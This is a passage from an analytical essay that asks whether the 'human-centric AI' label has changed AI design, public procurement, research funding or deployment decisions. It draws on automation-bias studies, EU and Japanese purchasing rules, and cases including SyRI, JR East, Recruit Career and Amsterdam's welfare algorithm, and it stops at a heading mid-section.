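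The stakes were only a few euros, and choosing between strangers on a screen leaves out much of what hiring involves. But most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, even the discriminatory one, and a recruiter judged on results may face the same incentive. Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

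In an American experiment, the AI had far more influence. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose between equally qualified candidates for 16 jobs, with advice from simulated AI models that had different degrees of racial bias. Participants picked white and non-white men at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, according to the University of Washington (2025), where the researchers work. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that participants with a biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. The gap between 90% and 55% may come from the task. People choosing between equally good candidates have little reason to reject a recommendation, while the European professionals had just written down their own preferences.

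Expertise doesn't solve the problem either. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Wang and colleagues attributed 45.5% of the errors that clinicians made with AI assistance to automation bias. The clinicians might not have done better alone, since the AI may have prevented other errors, but they often failed to catch its mistakes.

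Judges seem to be harder to influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithmic advice in courts, describes a first-of-its-kind field trial with 1,891 cases in which giving judges a risk assessment made no detectable difference. It also cites Stevenson and Doleac, who found that the influence of automated recommendations declined over time. The review treats both results as reassuring about automation bias. They are less reassuring about oversight, because judges who ignore a system also ignore its good advice, and their ignoring it does not make the system safer.

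### When oversight helped

The best evidence in favour of oversight comes from Denmark. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through its list before searching for themselves, or skip the list.

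Kaya and Bogers compared the share of available women whom recruiters contacted with the share of available men, so that a ratio of 1 means parity and a lower ratio means that women were less likely to hear about the job. They found these ratios:

- 0.81 where recruiters skipped the AI's list and only searched for themselves;
- 0.71 if, in the remaining vacancies, Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's top candidates;
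- 0.79 for the candidates whom recruiters actually contacted from the AI's list;
- 0.85 once the candidates whom they then found for themselves were included.

The recruiters corrected part of the AI's bias, and those who consulted the list got fairer results than those who ignored it. Fairer lists did not get fewer positive replies from candidates. Kaya and Bogers credit careful attention, since the ratio rose at each stage from seeing a CV to opening it to contacting the person.

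One reason for caution is that recruiters chose which vacancies to use the AI for, often according to how difficult they seemed, so the two groups of vacancies may differ in other ways. The study also treats every available CV as qualified, so part of the gap could reflect which jobs employers were advertising. Kaya also works at Jobindex. The company hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, so it is hard to know how they would have balanced their lists deliberately.

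Hiding gender is a design decision, and it may improve fairness as much as having a person review the list. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the AI learned its bias from the years when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

The Danish recruiters also had advantages that an override button doesn't provide. They were responsible for the final list, knew how to do the job without the AI, had a separate tool for doing it, and could see how many candidates replied positively. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had asked for that kind of feedback.

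Suppose the company with the interview software gives one recruiter 400 applicants to approve in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each, and the interviews last 20 minutes. She has an override button, an explanation of each score and a training certificate, but she doesn't have time to review the interviews, so the software decides who gets the job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is right to treat oversight as an organisational problem before an interface problem.

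European data protection officials have come to a similar view. The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist, EDPS (2026), defines human oversight as active and meaningful supervision, including stepping in when an output is wrong or biased. The same office wrote in TechDispatch (2025) that adding a person does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. By the checklist's definition, the recruiter with 400 applicants is not providing human oversight, even though the provider of her software could have met every item in the table.

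### A checklist and an index

Developers had a way to apply the EU's seven requirements long before the Act. In July 2020 the Commission's expert group published a self-assessment checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). More than 350 organisations and individuals had piloted an earlier version. Their comments changed the checklist, but that doesn't show whether the checklist changed their products.

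In one Swedish case, described in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in the Context of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021), Markus Borg and colleagues applied ALTAI to a driver-assistance system that was still in development. They found most of the list applicable and planned further development around it. They also decided, without needing anyone's approval, that they could disregard some parts on human agency and transparency, and that a supplier could not answer the larger questions about society and the environment by itself.

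Gaudeul and colleagues used ALTAI in their research as the starting point for sorting what their interviewees said. But organisations don't have to publish their answers, and there is no public record of a team altering or dropping a system after filling in the list, so ALTAI has no demonstrated effect on design. Some teams probably did fix things, most likely small ones such as missing documentation.

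In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) reviews 120 papers about people and AI at work and calls the term "human-centric" "operationally vacuous." Of the 76 papers on Industry 5.0, the EU's counterpart to Japan's Society 5.0, 54 proposed conceptual frameworks, and none had a formal model of how workplace design affects what workers gain from AI.

Espinal Maya defines the label in terms of productivity. In this definition, the boost that AI gives to workers, φ, depends on how much AI the firm has, D, and on five features of the workplace, W₁ to W₅: the interface, who has the authority to decide, how people and AI divide up tasks, how both learn from feedback, and the psychological and social conditions of work. A design is human-centric if improving any of the five would increase the boost, or ∂φ/∂Wₖ > 0 for every k. Espinal Maya offers a 36-item questionnaire that managers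 could use to try to measure this, but it has not yet been tested in the field.

But the definition is explicitly economic and omits dignity. Software that monitored warehouse workers every second could qualify if all five features paid off. The definition also omits the people an AI system judges, such as job applicants. It makes the label measurable but leaves out most of what the policymakers meant by it.

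### What developers do with ethics codes

Perhaps principles work less directly, by changing how engineers think. Andrew McNamara and colleagues tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), using the recently updated code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. In the study, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to 11 short scenarios involving ethical decisions at work. Telling some of them to consider the code had no observable effect on their choices, compared with a control group.

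The experiment counts against the idea that engineers will read and follow good principles once they are published, but it does not show that codes never work. Participants saw the code once, the situations were hypothetical, and they would not have to defend their answers to a manager. A company can also put a code into training, promotions and product reviews, none of which the experiment tested.

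David Gray Widder and colleagues found that many engineers already had ethical concerns but lacked the power to act on them. For *It's about power* (2023), they surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21, on five continents. The respondents worried about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance, and some doubted whether their industry should exist. Those who tried to act on their concerns were hindered by their employers' incentives and their own insecurity, such as the risk of losing a job. People with strong concerns were probably more likely to answer, so we can't infer from the study how common such concerns are. But the findings explain why a better-written principle might make little difference if the engineer who agrees with it can't stop the project.

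Most AI projects that fail do so for reasons other than ethics. For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), James Ryseff and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers. The leading causes were managers misunderstanding or miscommunicating the problem, too little good data, teams chasing the latest technology, inadequate infrastructure, and problems that were too hard for AI. Ethical principles were not among them. The study could have missed some projects that companies stopped on principle, because interviewees might not have called them failures. Still, when a company is reported to have abandoned an AI system for ethical reasons, it makes sense to check first whether the system worked.

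These studies of developers contain no product decision that a principle clearly changed, so they have no shown effect to report either.

### Microsoft's review and Google's pledge

Microsoft withdrew a working product feature under its own rules. In June 2022 it announced that its face-analysis service, Azure Face, would stop inferring people's emotions and attributes such as age, gender and hair. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. The decision came with the second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, which sets requirements for the company's product teams.

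Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, explained the decision at the time by citing experts inside and outside the company. They had pointed out that scientists do not agree on what emotions are, that inferences from faces may not hold across regions and groups of people, and that the feature raised privacy concerns. Microsoft kept the technology for some accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people.

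Scientific doubts about how well Microsoft's emotion recognition feature worked were not enough to end it, since they were public for years while Microsoft went on selling it. The law didn't require Microsoft to end it either. The AI Act was still a proposal, and the Commission's version mostly required companies only to tell people that they were using emotion recognition. Microsoft also went further than the final Act, which bans the practice only at work and in schools.

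The Standard seems to have added a step at which someone with the authority to withdraw the product had to decide whether it was fit for its purpose. Widder's engineers lacked that authority. But bad publicity about face analysis might have led to the same result, and the rule came from Microsoft's own AI principles, which do not use the "human-centric" label. This is a possible effect of the label, and the strongest of the company cases here.

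Google published AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

The pledge may have mattered for about four years. In October 2018, Google declined to bid for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would align with its AI principles, and that parts of the contract were outside its government certifications. The certifications would have been a problem even without the principles. In December 2022, Google won a share of the contract that replaced it.

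On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of prohibited applications. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Google only had to edit a web page. It didn't need permission from a regulator or a court, and it owed nobody compensation. Microsoft could rewrite its Standard just as freely, but it would then have to rebuild and relaunch a product it had publicly called unsound.

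Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people. In its new principles, Google instead commits to "appropriate human oversight", due diligence, and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, so it could build such a weapon and put a person in charge of it.

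## Has the label changed what governments buy and fund?

A government can turn a voluntary principle into an obligation without passing a law by writing it into a purchase contract. A supplier can't change a signed contract on its own, the way Google could drop its list of prohibited applications by editing a web page. If a city's contract for an AI system gives staff the right to override the system's output, the supplier has to deliver that feature or risk a claim for damages, and a company that refuses to offer it may lose the sale. Other customers may get the feature too, since giving it to everyone may be cheaper than maintaining a special version for one city.

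This only works if the buyer writes the principle down as a requirement. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that buyers rarely do. Officials endorse transparency and human oversight in general terms, then often leave suppliers to design how staff will work with the system. The argument is based on earlier research, not on a study of tenders.

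### One purchase, step by step

Abbasi and colleagues divide a purchase into six stages. The table applies these stages to a hypothetical city buying software that recommends which applicants should get social housing first, except that the requirement in the second row is their own example for a case-handling system.

| Stage | What the city could do | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Needs assessment | Decide whether to use AI for this at all, and which decisions staff must make themselves | The city buys a simpler tool, or nothing |
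| Tender specification | Require that staff can override every recommendation, and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision | The city rejects bids that don't offer this |
| Supplier evaluation | Give points for clear explanations, after caseworkers have tried each product | A confusing product scores lower, but a low price may make up for it |
| Contracting | Set rules for audits, model updates and fixing defects | A supplier that breaks the rules is in breach of contract |
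| Acceptance testing | Watch caseworkers handle sample cases, including some where the software is wrong | The city refuses to accept the system until the supplier fixes it |
| Monitoring | Check how often caseworkers override the software, and whether some groups wait longer | The supplier has to correct the system, or the city ends the contract |

The city has the most freedom at the first stage, when it can still decide not to use AI, although that decision may leave little evidence.

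When a city buys an AI system, EU procurement law says the city's requirements must relate to that system. The city can insist on an override function, but it can't turn a company away just for having no policy on human-centric AI. It also can't make substantial changes to the contract after signing without running a new tender, so if officials forget to ask for explanations of individual recommendations, they may have to wait years for another chance.

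Under the same law, if a supplier performs so badly that a public body ends its contract early, other public bodies may exclude it from their tenders. A company that sells mainly to governments therefore has good reason to avoid a breach.

### Amsterdam's terms and the EU's model clauses

Amsterdam was one of the first cities to write AI principles into its purchasing terms. According to *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, the city began in late 2019 to translate ethical frameworks, including those of the EU's expert group, into contract clauses. In the presentation *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems*, Prinsen (2023), a manager in the city's technology office, says the city wants technical transparency, procedural transparency and explainability from suppliers. Slides from the City of Amsterdam (2021) show that the terms also covered the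 quality of the system and its data.

The link between the principles and the contracts is unusually easy to trace here. But the city focused on transparency, which all the frameworks had in common, and a supplier can document an unfair system well and still sell it.

The city's clauses became the basis for a European version. The Procurement of AI Community's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023), from a network of public buyers that the Commission supports, adapted them for high-risk systems. The latest version is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). The Commission calls it a working document that does not reflect its official position, and no public body has to use it. These are the terms closest to the human-centric label:

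- The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The details closely follow Article 14 of the AI Act, including a "'stop' button or a similar procedure".
- An optional clause obliges the supplier to help the buyer explain to affected people what part the system played in a decision. This can extend to handing over source code and training data.
- The buyer may audit the supplier once a year, and whenever the system changes substantially, and may publish the conclusions.
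- If the supplier does not fix the defects that an audit finds by the buyer's deadline, it is "in default by operation of law".

Only the last clause could end a contract. The model clauses include no termination right, because buyers attach them to a larger contract. Under Dutch law, which governs Amsterdam's contracts, a supplier generally has to be in default before the customer can terminate over a breach that the supplier could still have fixed. Buyers elsewhere would need to check that their main contract or national law gives them the same right. The clauses don't cover rejecting a bid either, so the buyer would have to make accepting the clauses a condition of the tender.

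The clauses still go beyond the law in timing and scope. The AI Act's duties for systems that allocate public benefits do not start until December 2027, but a city that signs these clauses can demand effective oversight now. The buyer can also apply them to software that the Act does not count as AI, such as hand-written scoring rules.

However, the terms are vague where a supplier would most need specific instructions. The annex on accuracy contains no figures, just an instruction for the buyer to "describe here the required levels of accuracy". The annex on oversight measures is also blank, and the clause that refers to it is optional. The remaining risk only has to be "judged to be acceptable by the Supplier". A city that copied the clauses without filling in the annexes would have little to enforce beyond the general wording of the Act.

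In the blog post *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells considers the 2025 update to the clauses very minor. He writes that most of the changes aligned cross-references with the final text of the Act, and that the accompanying commentary does little to help buyers put the clauses into practice.

### Japan's purchasing guideline

Japan's government once considered a much broader use of its buying power. Nagao, Yasoshima and Hirosawa wrote in *How does generative AI learn*, an August 2023 report for the newspaper Nikkei, that policymakers envisaged requiring companies that bid for government contracts to follow the planned AI guidelines. This would have given the voluntary guidelines some force, because a company that ignored them could have lost public business.

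A weaker version of the idea seems to survive in the government's rules for buying generative AI. The Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital reforms, wrote the first edition with the two ministries behind the AI Guidelines for Business. A council of senior officials approved that edition in May 2025 (Digital Agency's *The Guideline for Japanese Governments' Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2025)) and version 2.0 in June 2026. The guideline binds officials, who are supposed to pass its requirements on to suppliers through specifications and contracts.

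This guideline has the most explicit link to the label of any purchasing instrument discussed here. Version 2.0, in force since 1 September 2026, opens with the aim of realising the three values in the 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. The benefits it lists next are mostly about efficiency, better policymaking and the competitiveness of Japan's AI industry.

The guideline has a purchasing checklist of 33 requirements. The first requires suppliers to be able to declare that they understand and act on the common principles in the AI Guidelines for Business. As evidence, officials can ask for the ministries' own checklist, which reduces the human-centric principle to one question. So the 2023 idea has probably become a declaration that generative AI suppliers make to national ministries, and most companies could make it without changing anything.

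Some other requirements go further. If the general public will use a system, the supplier must help people tell its output from a human's, limit harmful bias and discrimination, and include controls to prevent it from improperly steering users' decisions. If a ministry bought a chatbot to answer questions about when to start drawing a pension, the supplier would have to show how it stops the chatbot from pushing people towards one choice. Under the AI Guidelines for Business, companies should avoid manipulation, but under these requirements they could lose a sale over it.

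The Digital Agency expects officials to treat these "basic" items as mandatory when they choose a supplier, so a bid that fails one should lose. Other items, such as low environmental impact, only earn extra points, so a supplier can ignore that item and still win, even though sustainability is one of the three values the guideline aims to realise.

Officials can also drop or soften requirements depending on the risk, project stage and contract type. The items on bias and steering are mandatory by default only when members of the public use the system. If caseworkers use a tool to draft decisions on benefit claims, the bias item is not mandatory by default, even though any bias would harm the claimants. The Digital Agency suggests testing for bias before release in either case.

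Ending a contract would depend mostly on each ministry's standard terms. The guideline's summary of its separate contract checklist covers data rights and the supplier's duties over output, incidents, quality and the environment, but does not mention termination. The Digital Agency accepts that a supplier may be unable to guarantee a level of accuracy, and suggests that officials could instead pay for technical help to improve quality. Under that kind of contract, a supplier that did the agreed work could keep its payment even if the system performed badly.

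### The high-risk review

Every Japanese ministry has a chief AI officer who decides whether a proposed use of generative AI is high-risk. The guideline provides a form with three questions: whether a mistake in the output could have serious consequences, who will use the system, and whether staff will judge the output before anyone relies on it. If a project looks high-risk, the officer reports it to an advisory board of outside experts and officials.

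The board evaluates these projects and advises on reducing their risks, but its listed functions do not include vetoing them. The Digital Agency wants to allow riskier projects that could transform public administration, provided they have suitable safeguards. The review is therefore designed more to improve projects than to stop them.

The question about staff judgement could influence design. In one of the Digital Agency's examples, a ministry's system answers emails without anyone checking the replies. The agency rates this as high-risk, even though only one ministry uses it and mistakes are unlikely to be serious. Adding a check would probably lower the rating and save the ministry from reporting the project, so officials have a practical reason to keep a person involved. But the form only records whether someone checks, so a rushed check would count.

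The guideline does not apply at all to systems that handle classified information or sensitive information about national security and public order. Police and security agencies could buy such systems without going through the checklist or the board.

### Has anyone lost a contract?

According to the OECD's policy database entry *Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026), the advisory board has reviewed quarterly reports since June 2025, and all 25 national ministries had begun using generative AI by September 2025. The OECD does not mention any project that a ministry cancelled or redesigned after a review. The rules are meant to speed up adoption as well as provide safeguards, and the number of ministries using AI is evidence only that the adoption part is working.

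Japan's guideline has not yet been shown to affect what ministries buy. That may change, because version 2.0 has been in force for only three months and the first edition did not fully apply until the 2026 budget year.

Amsterdam's terms and the EU clauses are in the same grade. The city clearly based its clauses on ethical principles, but there is no evidence here that either set of terms caused a bid to fail or a contract to end. Abbasi and colleagues give no examples either, and leave testing their scheme to later research.

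Such cases may well exist. The EU publishes notices of larger public contracts in a database called Tenders Electronic Daily, and searching it for the clauses' wording would give a rough idea of how often buyers use them. The search would miss suppliers that read the terms and decided not to bid, and those that quietly changed their product to qualify. Suppliers that changed their product would be the strongest evidence that purchasing works, and interviews would be the best way to find them.

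### Can buyers enforce these terms?

Sanchez-Graells argues that the law leaves public bodies' use of AI largely unregulated, so purchasing officials end up as regulatory gatekeepers, a role they cannot carry out effectively. A town that buys one AI system every few years probably has nobody who can judge what error rate is acceptable or whether the supplier's test measured the right thing. The supplier knows far more about the product and can offer figures that suit its own interests.

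Buyers also lack bargaining power. A small town can't renegotiate the terms of a chatbot that a large American company sells to millions of customers. Even Japan's national ministries are only told to make reasonable efforts to find out what data a supplier trained its system on.

The best reply is that buyers can share the work. With model clauses, each town doesn't need to hire its own AI lawyer. In Japan, ministries can take technical questions to a central help desk at the Digital Agency. A national government is also a much more valuable customer than a town. Buyers can also refuse to use a product for sensitive work. Japanese officials generally may not put confidential information into services that anyone can use by accepting standard terms. If those terms don't meet a ministry's needs, officials should consider negotiating a contract instead, under the guideline.

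This reply is more convincing about writing the terms than about enforcing them. Under the EU clauses, the buyer pays for any outside auditor and usually owes the supplier a fee for its time, unless the audit finds a breach. A town with a tight budget may never order an audit. If it did find a serious breach, ending the contract could leave its staff without the software they use every day, so it might well prefer to extend the deadline.

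One item in Japan's checklist would help with that by requiring suppliers to design their systems so that the government can switch vendors reasonably easily, for example by using standard interfaces. The aim is to avoid overpaying a single supplier, but a ministry that can switch can also more easily insist on the rest of its contract. This requirement may therefore do more to enforce human-centric AI than the declaration at the top of the list, even though it has little to do with the concept.

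### Research grants

Governments also decide which AI research to fund. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, asks applicants to complete an ethics self-assessment. AI is one of the sensitive subjects on the form, along with human embryos, animals and personal data. Ethics experts then screen the proposals the Commission intends to fund. They can ask for a fuller assessment and attach conditions to the grant, such as appointing an independent ethics adviser. The Commission can reject a proposal or end a project that is ethically unacceptable.

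The Commission's 2021 guidance for these projects, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, builds on the work of the EU's expert group. It includes respect for human agency among its principles and suggests tasks for each stage of development. In theory, grant conditions are well suited to making a principle change a design, because they can be enforced much like contract clauses and reach researchers before they have built anything.

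It is hard to tell whether the label has changed what governments buy and fund, because ethics reports on individual projects are mostly confidential. One example is iBorderCtrl, on which the EU spent about 4.5 million euros under its previous research programme, Horizon 2020. The project included software that questioned travellers through an on-screen avatar and looked for signs of lying in their faces. It had an ethics adviser, and the researchers still built and tested the system. Patrick Breyer, a German politician who later became a member of the European Parliament, sued for access to the project's ethical and legal assessments, and the EU's courts granted only part of his request.

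The project began in 2016, before the expert group existed, so it can't show whether the 2019 guidelines made later reviews stricter. There is no evidence here that Horizon Europe's ethics reviewers refused an AI project or made researchers redesign one, although any conditions that changed a project would be in files that outsiders rarely see.

The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development, has a firmer rule. Its 2021 regulation denies funding for lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of "meaningful human control" over decisions to select and attack people, with an exception for defensive countermeasures. Autonomous weapons were among the red lines the expert group abandoned, but the European Parliament had called for a ban on them in 2018, before the group published its guidelines, so that call probably influenced the rule more than the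 label did. The rule also applies only to EU money, so a member state can still pay for such weapons from its own defence budget.

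## Has the label stopped an AI system from being deployed?

Ethics reviewers of research grants work mostly in confidence, but a company or public body that drops an AI system people already know about usually has to explain why. Some of the best-documented examples come from Japan and the Netherlands. They became well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often principles stop a project, but we can compare the reasons for each decision.

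### A child-protection tool that failed its tests

Japan's Children and Families Agency spent about 1 billion yen ($6.7 million) on an AI system to help child-protection staff judge whether children in temporary custody could safely return to their parents. The agency trained the system on 5,000 confirmed cases of abuse, according to Unseen Japan, a news site relaying a report in the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun. The system would have advised the staff, who would still have made the decision.

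By March 2025 the agency had put its AI tool for detecting child abuse on hold. The tool's 62% failure rate seems to have been enough to stop it without a campaign. If a score is too low, a child may return to a violent home, and if it is too high, staff may keep a child from its parents for no reason. *Lessons from a Japanese fiasco on AI tool for child abuse detection* (Sakamaki, 2025) describes the decision as a delay to the national rollout, so the agency may try again.

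Accuracy is the only recorded reason for not deploying the system, so the case doesn't show that the label had an effect. Japan's guidelines do ask organisations to assess risks, but an agency that had spent 1 billion yen on a system would probably have tested it anyway.

Mie Prefecture did deploy a similar system. In January 2019, Inquirer's *AI to help tackle child abuse cases in Japan prefecture* (2019) reported that the prefecture wanted AI to help decide whether children needed temporary custody, to speed up decisions and reduce the workload. The national government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI two months later. According to Aitken's *Girl dies from abuse after AI system computed she was likely safe* (2023), the authorities admitted in 2023 that the AI had influenced a decision not to take a girl into custody, and that she had later died in her mother's care.

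The governor, Katsuyuki Ichimi, replied that "the AI figures are only for reference" and stressed the judgement of the staff in charge. Human-centric guidance also recommends that people decide and AI assists. The national tool would have had the same safeguard, but the agency evidently did not think this made up for the wrong scores.

### JR East's search for former prisoners

In July 2021 East Japan Railway Company (JR East), which runs trains in and around Tokyo, added face recognition to some of its security cameras. The company planned to look for wanted suspects, people behaving suspiciously, and certain former prisoners and people on parole. Station staff could have questioned the people the cameras detected and checked their belongings.

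The public learned of JR East's face recognition plan from the Yomiuri Shimbun on 21 September. A coalition of civil society groups then sent the company a protest and a list of questions. The Citizens Liaison Committee Against Wiretapping Law's *Protest and Questionnaire (JR East, Face Recognition Surveillance Camera)* cited reports that the company had installed the system in more than 8,000 cameras in stations and trains.

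JR East suspended the search for former prisoners after the Yomiuri report, according to *Japan*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the news coverage. The company said it had not yet entered any former prisoner's photograph. *The Use of Live Facial Recognition Technology by Private Entities* (Ozaki, 2022) attributes the criticism to the company's failure to fully disclose how it would operate the system. It adds that the company later withdrew some of the system's operations, so the rest of the system stayed in place.

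JR East gave up a use it had planned, so the change was a constraint. But publicity seems to have caused it, and nothing on record links it to the label, so this case also shows no effect from the label. The Social Principles, under which organisations should respect constitutional rights and privacy, had been public for more than two years when the company switched on the cameras.

### Recruit's scores for job applicants

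Recruit Career ran Rikunabi, a website where Japanese students look for their first jobs. In March 2018 it began selling "Rikunabi DMP Follow", which used students' details and browsing records to predict how likely each was to turn down a particular company's job offer. The service scored more than 74,000 students. According to Japan Press Weekly, a publication of the Japanese Communist Party, 34 companies bought the data for a total of at least 130 million yen.

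Students could have missed out on a job because of the scores. One personnel officer told the media that if two students were equally good, it was efficient to focus on the one with a 5% chance of declining rather than the one with a 50% chance. A student wrongly judged likely to decline would have had no reason to suspect it, since Recruit had not told users that it was selling these predictions.

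The main objector on record was Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. Recruit Career ended the service on 4 August 2019, and three weeks later the commission formally admonished the company for mishandling personal data (Recruit Career, *Administrative Admonishment and Administrative Directive regarding “Rikunabi DMP Follow”*, 2019). The commission admonished the company again in December, this time along with its parent, Recruit (Recruit Holdings, 2019). According to Japan Press Weekly, the Employment Security Law forbids job sites to pass on applicants' personal information without their consent.

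Recruit kept selling the scores for more than four months after the government adopted the Social Principles, and stopped only when it was in trouble with a regulator. The recorded reasons for stopping come from older law, so this case shows no effect of the label.

The label could still have added something to privacy law. Recruit's main offence was failing to get consent, so the same scoring might have been lawful if its terms had included a clear clause and students had clicked "agree" because they needed the website to find work. Privacy law only partly covers the question of dignity, which is whether an employer should judge applicants by a prediction of their loyalty. The AI Guidelines for Business now address that question only through their loosely worded request about profiling.

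### IBM Japan's pay reviews

In 2019 IBM Japan began using its Watson AI to help managers assess employees and set their pay. A union with members at the company, the Japan Metal, Manufacturing, Information and Telecommunication Workers' Union (JMITU), asked how the system worked and was not satisfied with the answers. In April 2020 it complained to a labour relations commission that IBM Japan had refused to bargain in good faith, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan* (2022). The union was worried about privacy, discrimination and managers relying too much on the AI.

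IBM Japan and the union JMITU settled on 1 August 2024, though HRD's *'Remarkable': IBM Japan ordered to disclose AI's role in personnel evaluation* gives the impression that the commission imposed the outcome. According to JMITU's statement of the terms, IBM Japan agreed to disclose all the factors the AI handles in salary reviews and explain how they relate to the evaluation criteria in the company's wage rules. Another term covers questions the union raises for a specific reason, such as a member receiving no pay rise.

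IBM Japan did not agree to withdraw the system or change how it works, and it still used the AI in pay decisions. Employees did benefit from gaining information that might help them contest a bad assessment, and managers who know they will have to explain a score may use it more carefully.

The dispute went to the commission because Japanese labour law requires employers to bargain in good faith, a duty that long predates AI principles. HRD reports that IBM Japan confirmed the settlement but would not explain what had led to the disclosure. The union's concerns overlap with the idea of "human-centric AI", but the case does not show that the label affected the system.

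### The court case against SyRI

The System Risk Indication, or SyRI, was a legal instrument that let Dutch public bodies combine their data to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Seven parties, including a human rights organisation, sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court decided that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The court summarised its decision in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020).

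The court found that the state's interest in catching fraud did not justify the intrusion into people's privacy. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* (2020) reports that the government had to stop using the system. The government did not appeal.

The SyRI judgment is the clearest case of a rule ending a system, but the rule was a treaty from 1950. The claimants brought their case in 2018, a year before the EU's expert group published its definition of human-centric AI. The record doesn't show that the label contributed to the judgment, and the court could have reached the same decision without it. Supporters of the label can still fairly see the judgment as a win for their values, because the definition includes respect for fundamental rights. The judgment's effect on Dutch policy was also limited, because in 2024 parliament passed another law on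 data sharing between public bodies, which critics call "Super SyRI".

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare algorithm

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, when it was also writing AI ethics into its purchasing terms. The software was supposed to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers had made these decisions themselves, and according to the city's figures, more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Investigations are unpleasant for applicants, because officials can ask for their bank statements and visit their homes.

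The city followed nearly all the advice available to it. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was a type whose reasoning is easy to follow, and it used 15 facts about each applicant, excluding gender and ethnicity. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of the effects on privacy and human rights, training on automation bias, and three stages of human review before anyone could lose a benefit. Officials hoped to save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

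#### Who objected

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to stop the experiment. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also opposed it. In response, the city removed age and some other variables but continued the experiment.

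Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a copy of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The elected city council learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

#### What the tests found

The city tested the first version on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the results for people with and without Dutch nationality. In the formulas below, TP is the number of people the model correctly flagged for investigation, FP is the number it incorrectly flagged, and TN is the number it correctly did not flag.

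| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | FP / all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Flags that were wrong | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Blameless applicants who were flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of applicants wrongly flagged, so that pointless investigations would fall equally on each group.

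Equalizing the share of applicants wrongly flagged would leave other inequalities in place. That share is the share flagged multiplied by the share of flags that were wrong, so for non-Dutch applicants it is 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%. To lower it to the Dutch figure of 13.70% without changing how often a flag was wrong, the city would have had to flag about 41% of non-Dutch applicants. That is still more than the 35% of Dutch applicants it flagged, and a flag would still have been more likely to be wrong for a Dutch applicant. Someone has to decide which inequality matters most, and ethical guidelines that simply call for fairness don't settle that.

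The city then gave some past cases in the training data more weight and others less, until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged. Parents fared worse than before relative to other applicants, an effect the city had not looked for. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely than before to find a problem.

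#### Why the city stopped

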